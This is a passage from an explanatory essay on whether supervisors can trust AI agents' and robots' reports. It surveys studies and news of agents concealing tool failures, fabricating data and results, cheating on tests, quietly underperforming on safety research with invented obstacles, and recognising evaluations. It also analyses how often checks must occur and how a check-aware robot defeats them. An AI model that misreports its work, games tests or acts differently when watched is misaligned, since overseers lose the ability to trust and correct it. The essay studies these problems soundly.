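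- pressure, such as an editor who warns that missing a deadline may mean replacement
- an incentive, such as a reward or a better ranking
- an opportunity, such as a system that checks only whether the attachments are complete
- a conflict, such as a department that wants its original conclusion preserved despite contrary evidence

Broken tools always returned an explicit error message, so the agent had the facts it needed for an honest report. The tools broke at the same point in both versions. Another language model, Claude Fable 5, judged whether each report was deceptive. On a sample of 100, its verdicts matched those of human volunteers 97 percent of the time.

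| Model | Using tools and reporting results | Coding | Long tasks with changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% → 36.8% | 1.6% → 31.7% | 1.5% → 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% → 36.0% | 20.4% → 64.4% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% → 80.6% | 4.3% → 21.9% | 21.7% → 99.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% → 54.8% | 4.9% → 40.1% | 3.1% → 99.6% |
| Average of all nine | 9.8% → 51.3% | 9.7% → 37.3% | 31.3% → 87.0% |

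Under neutral conditions, several of these models were honest nearly all the time. This is an improvement on the earlier results, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. But a model's honesty under neutral conditions poorly predicted its honesty when it had something to gain. Grok 4.5 was among the most honest models in the long tasks under neutral conditions, but it deceived in almost all of those tasks when the researchers added an inducement.

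The long tasks also leave the most room for ordinary error, because new facts arrive partway through and the agent has to correct its earlier records. An agent that loses track of the changes will leave a false record without gaining anything from it, which may partly explain Claude Opus 5's high neutral rate.

Incentives produced the most deception in the tool tasks for eight of the nine models. But when Xu, Yu and colleagues added other inducements to an incentive, Claude Opus 5 deceived less. Its deception rate fell from 58.7 percent with one inducement to 19.3 percent with four, while outright refusals rose from 24.2 to 57 percent. If the model were deceiving out of calculation, it should have deceived more when given more reasons to. The researchers suggest that the extra inducements made the manipulation obvious and triggered the model's safety training.

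### Incidents that users posted online

Laboratory tests can't show what happens in ordinary use. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) therefore collected screenshots and shared transcripts posted on X (formerly Twitter). They define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of a system's developers or users. They also counted related behaviour that was covert or conflicted with those goals, but not both, so their total includes agents that openly ignored an instruction.

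Their search returned 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. One language model screened out irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, and a second scored those out of 9. A score of 5 means the post contains clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than a mundane one. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents with a score of at least 5. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5 and only one scored 8.

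Some of the incidents closely resemble a false survey report. Claude Opus 4.6, which also scored the posts, told a user that it had saved some files and confirmed this when asked to check, but it had saved nothing. Another agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard and made up data to show that the fix worked. When the user confronted it, it said it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". That explanation is weak evidence of a motive, because the agent had just been making things up.

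The main problem with this method is selection bias. The incidents come from one website, where people post what surprises them. The sample misses false reports that nobody catches, which a supervisor has most reason to worry about. Some posts may also be fakes or misunderstandings, despite the researchers' filters. The 698 incidents also don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed honestly in the same five months.

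Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say this could reflect a greater tendency to scheme, heavier use of agents, or people posting better evidence. The collection does show that agents also make false reports to users who are not trying to provoke them.

### When cheating hides how able a model is

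In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that it couldn't measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that it could complete half the time. The model often broke the rules or exploited loopholes. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving them out removed so much data that the estimate became useless, and METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust.

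This result is a problem for anyone who defines trust by performance alone, even though cheating on a test does not always involve lying about it. Xu could treat the drone's intentions as a separate matter because his measure of its performance did not depend on them. METR, however, had to decide what to do about the cheating before it could say how well the model performed.

Misbehaviour was much rarer in a test based on ordinary work. Transformer reports that OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on real coding tasks from its employees, and in about one in 400 the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results. At that rate, a supervisor who gives an agent a dozen tasks a day would encounter such a case about once a month.

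OpenAI decided that a later model was not honest enough to release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports researchers' concerns about OpenAI's models, including that they hid mistakes and made up data in testing. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will look for the root cause and train later models on the same base to behave correctly. These accounts all draw on newspaper reports and give no figures for how often the problems occurred. But OpenAI gave up a planned launch over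 the problem, so it presumably didn't regard it as an artefact of testing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes its finding that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

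### Error, habit or strategy

A false report from an agent can have three causes. The agent may have made an error, such as misreading a tool's output. It may have a habit of reporting success because its training rewarded work that looked successful. Or it may be misleading the user strategically, because the user's false belief helps it towards some further goal. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) similarly distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a system produces unfounded content but gains nothing from the listener's response.

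Error can't explain all of these results. In one log that Guo, Liu and colleagues examined, an agent looking up a drug dose recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific dose. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes an agent that used up its quota of queries while cleaning out a Gmail account, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted everything eligible. Another agent was supposed to add and remove items in a Spotify account. It stopped removing them after a notice threatened its future eligibility, marked the task complete, and mentioned only the additions.

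Habit is the best-supported explanation for why agents conceal tool failures. Guo, Liu and colleagues point out that developers train language models to give answers that look helpful and complete, while a failed tool often produces only a brief note that the agent can pass over. They conclude that concealment can arise without any explicit aim to deceive. This would explain why requiring a set answer format increased concealment, and why directly instructing agents to report problems reduced it but did not eliminate it.

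An investigation by OpenAI comes closer to showing the cause. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that users began complaining in late August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was quietly doing poor work on AI safety research. In tests, the model completed 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist in safety scenarios and 16 percent in comparable capabilities scenarios. It should have refused openly, but it cited invented obstacles or just stopped. OpenAI found that a grading tool scored hidden refusals higher than open ones, the same kind of flaw as in the coastline drone's score. It found no evidence that the model was deliberately sabotaging research to deceive users.

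A model's habit of making false reports is deception in the sense used here if a grader rewarded the reports because they fooled it. The grader's false belief is then part of the reason the habit exists, even if the model has no plan to deceive. If the model merely learned to end every task with a cheerful summary, its false reports are errors caused by training rather than deception. Outsiders can seldom tell which happened, because they can't see what the graders rewarded.

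The best evidence that agents misreport strategically is DecepEval's finding that false reports rose by an average of 42 percentage points when the agent had something to gain. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collect some of the critics' objections to evaluations of this kind: the situations are artificial, the prompts may encourage a model to play the part of a deceptive AI, and a model that can deceive when set up to do so may have no tendency to do so otherwise. Parts of DecepEval are open to such criticism. For example, when a department demands that its original conclusion stand, an agent that hides the contrary evidence may be obeying one boss at the expense of another.

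*MCAIR* (2026) studies the same kind of false report but calls it "completion unfaithfulness", on the grounds that "deception" is ambiguous. That is a fair correction to a definition of deception based only on comparing the report with the record, but it makes little difference to the user, who still has a report of work that the agent did not do.

The criticism about artificial prompts also has less force against the simpler tests. Guo, Liu and colleagues only broke a file reader, which also happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a similar test, called "Broken Search Tool", among its checks for deception. On this evidence, current agents often conceal failures they have information about, mostly through habit. They can also respond to incentives in ways that look strategic, but how often they do so outside a test is unknown.

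### Robots that judge their own success

A robot that runs on a language model has many failures to report. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested models that can interpret images as well as text. OpenAI's Astra succeeded in 76 of 182 attempts at handling objects, and Anthropic's Fable succeeded in 45. Asked to find something to sit on and sit down, Google's Gemini 4 Argon came within 20 centimetres of the target and performed a sitting action in seven of eight attempts. It never ended up seated, but a report that listed only its actions would have sounded like success.

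Several research groups have checked whether current AI systems admit their failures. *From Language to Action* (2026) compared a simulated robot's actual outcomes with its language model's judgment of them, and found that models could "hallucinate success" after failing. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents write code to make a robot handle objects, then describe what they had done and state whether they had succeeded, based on camera images, contact sensors and the robot's own state. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, as robot operators.

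| Test | Agent | Failed attempts reported as successes |
|---|---|---|
| CodeActionBench | Astra | 15.0% |
| CodeActionBench | Two systems running on Claude Opus | 34.2% and 26.8% |
| RUIBench | Codex | 70.9% |
| RUIBench | Claude Code | 82.1% |

In CodeActionBench, Astra correctly reported 70 percent of its failures, compared with 36.8 and 29.3 percent for the Opus systems. The remaining attempts ended without a claim, in some cases because the agent had used up its budget. The instructions told agents to stop when they had finished or could not proceed, so reporting failure was a normal way to end. That may have encouraged honest reporting, as dropping the fixed answer format did for agents working with files.

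For most of their false claims, the agents in *RUIBench* had already received enough evidence to recognise the error. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agent had received could recognise 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's. The agents made most of these claims without taking another look. Telling them when an individual action had failed reduced the share of failures reported as successes only from 87.5 to 81.2 percent.

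This looks more like carelessness than strategy. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), another test of such agents, supports that reading but can't rule out the alternatives. Many of the false reports of success came from agents that had made no progress. These agents might have misjudged the situation or reported success as a default way to end the task, and the test can't distinguish the two. One model also failed to report success in 201 of the 399 attempts in which it reached the goal, which would be unlikely if it were trying to look successful.

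*AI Deception* goes further and claims that deception carries over from language models to robots and other embodied systems. These tests show that false reports carry over, but not what purpose, if any, they serve. To investigate this, researchers could adapt DecepEval's paired design. They could have a robot fail at the same grasp twice, once in a routine task and once when it would gain something by reporting success, and compare its reports. *Lies We Can See* (2026) has begun to study deception by embodied agents in social interactions, where they can mislead with movements as well as words.

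A supervisor can see how unreliable such a report may be without knowing the purpose behind it. Suppose the coastline drone runs on a language model, completes half its surveys, and always reports success when it does. If it also reports success after 15 percent of its failures, a report of success is right 87 percent of the time, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.87. If it does so after 82 percent of its failures, the figure is 55 percent, barely above the 50 percent chance of success she would assume without a report.

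## Can a supervisor tell an honest robot from one that only performs well?

Researchers had a record of every attempt, so they could work out how often those agents made false reports. A supervisor often has only the reports, and a high rate of reported success is weak evidence that the reports are true.

Suppose the coastline supervisor is choosing between two drones. One surveys 80 percent of its stretches successfully and admits that it missed the rest. The other succeeds on only 60 percent but reports half its failures as successes, so it also claims 80 percent. However many reports she reads, she can't tell from them which drone is honest.

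### Checking the successes

She can tell them apart by comparing some of the reported successes with the raw video. The honest drone passes every check. The other passes 75 percent of them, because only 60 of every 80 stretches it reports as surveyed really were. If she starts with even odds, the probability that a drone is the honest one after n clean checks is

1 / (1 + 0.75ⁿ)

This comes to 81 percent after five clean checks and 95 percent after ten. One failed check would show that the drone is not the honest one, since the honest drone never fails any.

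Honest drones also make mistakes, though. If a logging bug makes 5 percent of an honest drone's reported successes false, a failed check is only five times as likely for a drone that hides its failures as for the honest one (25 percent against 5), and seven clean checks would outweigh it. The checks also don't show why an entry is false. A drone with a bug that falsified a quarter of its reported successes would fail as often as the one that hides its failures. To distinguish them, the supervisor would have to see whether the false entries occur where they raise the drone's score.

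These figures assume that a dishonest drone hides many failures. If only 5 percent of its reported successes were false, it would have a 36 percent chance of passing all of 20 random checks. Good performance makes concealment harder to find, because a drone that seldom fails has few failures to hide. A drone that succeeds on 98 percent of stretches and hides half its failures makes about one false report in every 99 reported successes.

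A quicker method is to cause a failure, for example by covering the drone's camera for one stretch, and see whether the drone reports it. The honest drone always does, and the other does half the time. The table shows the probability that a drone is honest, again starting from even odds.

| Kind of check | After 5 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Random reported successes | 81% | 95% |
| The same, if 5% of an honest drone's reported successes are false | 77% | 91% |
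| Planted failures | 97% | 99.9% |

### A robot that recognises a check

All these calculations assume that the drone behaves the same whether or not anyone checks it. Suppose instead that it recognises half the checks in advance and reports truthfully on those. It then passes 87.5 percent of checks on reported successes, and after ten clean checks the supervisor is only 79 percent sure that she has the honest drone. If it recognises every check, she learns nothing from checking, however many times she does it.

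This is a practical concern for software built on language models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they read prompts from tests and from ordinary use. From this activity, a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart in every model, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted how strongly models registered that they were being tested. This changed the models' safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied from model to model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that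 saying they are being tested has little effect on what models do. It nevertheless calls this awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", and mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

This problem affects planted failures more than random checks. A covered camera may look like a test to the drone. But if the supervisor picks stretches of the flight at random after the drone has filed its report, the drone can't tell from the flight which ones she will pick. Its software could still respond to how often she checks overall.

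### How often to look

Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019), in *To Monitor Or Not*, treat this as a game between a supervisor and a robot that has to bring coffee and a parcel to an employee. The safe plan is to make two trips. The risky plan is to carry both on one tray, which is quicker but might ruin the parcel. Some supervisors would allow the single tray and others would stop the robot, and the robot doesn't know which kind it has.

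Sengupta and colleagues suggest that the robot in this game might want to save effort because a company rents it out or because it serves several supervisors, so it does not serve only one person's goals. It is not malicious or lazy. The table gives the robot's costs when the supervisor objects to the single tray.

| What the supervisor does | Cost of the safe plan | Cost of the risky plan |
|---|---|---|
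| Doesn't look | 17.80 | 13.54 |
| Checks the plan in advance | 17.80 | 23.54 |
| Watches the delivery | 17.80 | 26.54 |

Always watching and never watching are both unstable strategies for the supervisor. If she always watches, the robot follows the safe plan and makes two trips, so she has wasted her time. But it takes the risk of using one tray if she never watches, and then she wishes she had been watching. The usual solution in game theory would have both sides choose at random, but then the robot would sometimes take the risky plan. Sengupta and colleagues instead look for the least monitoring that makes the safe plan better for the robot every time.

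If she watches a fraction p of deliveries, the robot prefers the safe plan when

13.54(1 − p) + 26.54p > 17.80

which means watching about 33 percent of the time. The robot has to expect her to keep this up, even though it gives her no reason to once it always behaves safely.

The supervisor would have to check plans in advance more often, about 43 percent of the time, but this is much less work. The researchers put her effort at 0.95 for reading a safe plan and 8 for watching a safe delivery, so her average effort per delivery would be 0.4 instead of 2.6. But this saving depends on the robot's honesty. Sengupta and colleagues assume that it "does not lie", and in particular that it never shows her one plan and carries out another. A supervisor who isn't sure of that has to watch deliveries instead.

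The same reasoning applies to false reports if she can check them against something the drone can't alter. If a false entry gains the drone's software one point when she misses it and loses it nine when she catches it, honest entries score higher on average as long as she checks more than 10 percent of entries at random. This works only if the penalty is part of the score the software maximizes.

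People do not easily find the right amount of monitoring. Sengupta and colleagues asked 32 graduate students to divide an hour between monitoring the robot and grading exam papers for money. The best choice was just under 20 minutes of monitoring. On the first of five attempts, five students came close, 18 monitored too much, and nine monitored too little and lost money when the robot took the risky plan. Their choices improved with feedback, but Zahedi (2023) reports in *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction* that they still differed significantly from the best choice on the last attempt. In a second study with 26 people, she told half of them the minimum amount of monitoring they needed, and that half stayed close to it.

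Trust also affects how much people check. In another of Zahedi's studies, 62 people supervised a robot for ten rounds, rated their trust in it after each round, and could earn extra points by labelling images instead of monitoring. She estimated that people in the lowest quarter of the trust scale monitored 67 percent of the time and those in the highest quarter 28 percent. The overall correlation between trust and monitoring was weak, at −0.21, but it is still a reason to fix the rate of checking in advance. A drone that hides its failures would earn trust with its good reports, and its supervisor would then check fewer of them.

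### What a single trust rating leaves out

In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), Xie, Bodala and colleagues tested whether people distinguish between a robot's ability and its intentions when deciding whether to let it work alone. They recruited 400 people online to supervise a simulated drone. Half believed the drone chose where to go, and the rest believed another player chose for it.

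The drone first searched for targets at one of two locations, which differed in weather and number of targets. The researchers varied its capability by changing its success rate. The more capable version succeeded 100 percent of the time in clear weather, 83 percent in rain and 66 percent in thunderstorms, while the less capable version succeeded 66 percent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms. They varied its intention by changing how much risk it took. One version went for more targets despite a high chance of failure, and the other preferred safer options.

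In each of five scenarios, participants predicted what the drone would do, then either let it decide or gave up points to take control. After seeing the result, they rated the drone's capability, its risk tolerance and their trust in it. Then they made similar decisions about mapping and firefighting, without seeing results. Mapping needed the same ability as searching but involved a choice between accuracy and coverage. Firefighting needed a new ability but involved the same kind of risk as searching.

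Participants mostly recognised both qualities, but many misjudged the incapable, cautious drone. Almost a quarter of those who thought they were supervising a robot called it highly capable and conservative, as did just over half of those who thought another player was in charge. Xie and colleagues point out that a cautious drone picks easier jobs and so succeeds more often. A robot's good record can therefore reflect its choice of jobs as well as its ability.

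The researchers then compared statistical models of when the 200 people in the robot group let the drone decide. The full model used ratings of capability and intention, the participant's own preference, and the part of reported trust that the two ratings didn't explain. The table shows how much worse the other models did on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra variables. A gap of more than 10 usually counts as large.

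| Information in the model | Gap from the full model |
|---|---|
| All except the unexplained part of trust | 37 |
| All except capability | 39 |
| Self-reported trust only | 82 |
| All except intention | 84 |

Self-reported trust predicted these decisions poorly because the effect of the drone's intention depended on the person. People who preferred risk were more likely to let the drone decide if they thought it preferred risk too, while cautious people were less likely to in that case. A trust rating of 70 doesn't show which risks the drone will take in a new task, or whether the supervisor would take them. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the trust-only model also left out participants' preferences. The gaps between the models don't show how many decisions each would have got wrong.

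This is better evidence against a single trust rating than the experiments on broken promises, because participants had to give something up when they chose. But "intention" here means an attitude to risk, and neither version of the drone deceived anyone. Participants could learn the drone's attitude by watching its choices, but watching would not show a supervisor that a drone was hiding its failures.

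### Estimating two hidden quantities

A program can represent competence and intention separately by keeping a probability for every combination of the two. If OPTIMo tracked a second quantity with 300 bins like the first, it would have 90,000 combinations to update.

As in Xu's sessions, the larger difficulty is finding evidence that separates them. In the example of the two drones, let c be the share of stretches a drone really surveys and h the share of its failures that it hides. The share it reports as successful is

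c + (1 − c)h

A reported success rate of 80 percent fits a drone that succeeds 80 percent of the time and never reports a failure as a success (c = 0.8, h = 0). It also fits a drone with c = 0.6 and h = 0.5, or c = 0.5 and h = 0.6. Collecting more reports makes the 80 percent estimate more precise but can't distinguish these cases, so the supervisor has to check whether reported successes are real. If 75 percent of them are, then c is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and h must be 0.5.

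Estimating h takes many checks. If 75 out of 100 pass, the true pass rate is between about 67 and 83 percent, given the usual margin of error. The drone could then be hiding from 40 to 57 percent of its failures, even if the supervisor knows the reported rate exactly.

*Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) presents a working model with separate quantities for intention and capability, though the robot uses it to understand a person. The two shop together, but only the person knows the shopping list, and neither can pick up every item. The robot has to estimate what she wants, what she can pick up and what she thinks the robot can pick up. With ten possible lists and 20 levels for each of the two capability estimates, every state of the shop would become 4,000 states. The researchers handle this by sampling possible futures instead of calculating them all.

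Lee and colleagues warn that a robot that infers what a person wants without knowing what she can do may get it wrong. If she leaves an item on the shelf, she may not want it or may be unable to lift it. Their robot learns her capability by counting her successes and failures, so it has to see both what she tries and whether it works. It also assumes that she acts consistently towards her goal. A supervisor who used the same model to judge her drone instead would often lack those observations, and a drone that concealed its objective would break that assumption.

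Programs like OPTIMo estimate what the supervisor thinks of the robot. Her opinions of its competence and intentions are hard to separate because evidence about one affects the other. Zahedi showed 123 people videos of a robot that changed their view of its performance, process or purpose. When it helped a participant's friend win a block-stacking contest, as she had asked, its performance ratings rose more than its purpose ratings. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), 68 percent of participants reported high trust in the judgement of a robot that was attentive but not very competent. Evidence about competence can also affect opinions of intentions. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, the lost connection lowered ratings of the robots' integrity.

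Most models represent trust as one number, which avoids the problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that several dimensions might represent trust more accurately than the single one their program uses. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) still estimates a single hidden trust state and compares it with answers to "How much do you trust the robot?". In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (2026), Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues review 101 models published from 2013 to 2023 and argue that such models need to move beyond "static, performance-based metrics".

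*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) models a self-driving car that repeatedly changes lanes among human drivers. It uses two linked hidden quantities: a driver's current strategy, which changes quickly, and her belief about the car, which changes slowly. But the car uses them to infer the driver's state and plan how to influence it. A supervisor who wants to know whether a robot is honest needs a model for inferring the robot's hidden state.

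### When performance is enough

A supervisor can do without any of this if dishonesty has no way to affect her. That requires four conditions:

- She sees the outcomes directly.
- The controller is fixed, and someone can inspect it.
- The robot makes no reports that she has to believe.
- No outside party can control the robot or change its software.

If the supervisor sees the outcomes herself, a hidden failure can't raise her opinion of the robot. If the controller is fixed, the robot's past performance is a guide to its future performance, and inspection can show whether its objective rewards misleading her. Inspection matters even for a robot that can't speak, since Chen and colleagues' simulated arm misled people just by dropping bottles. The last condition excludes cases like the test Roombas, whose users could see that their floors were clean but not where the robots' pictures went.

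Xu's studies, which used live video and no survey reports, came close to meeting all four, although the versions that learned from their supervisors' steering were not strictly fixed.

The coastline supervisor doesn't meet the first and third conditions when she relies on a log of 25 kilometres she didn't watch. She could go back to judging performance alone by ignoring the log and scoring the survey from the raw video, provided the drone's software can't alter the video. At the drone's usual speed, that would take her about half an hour per flight.
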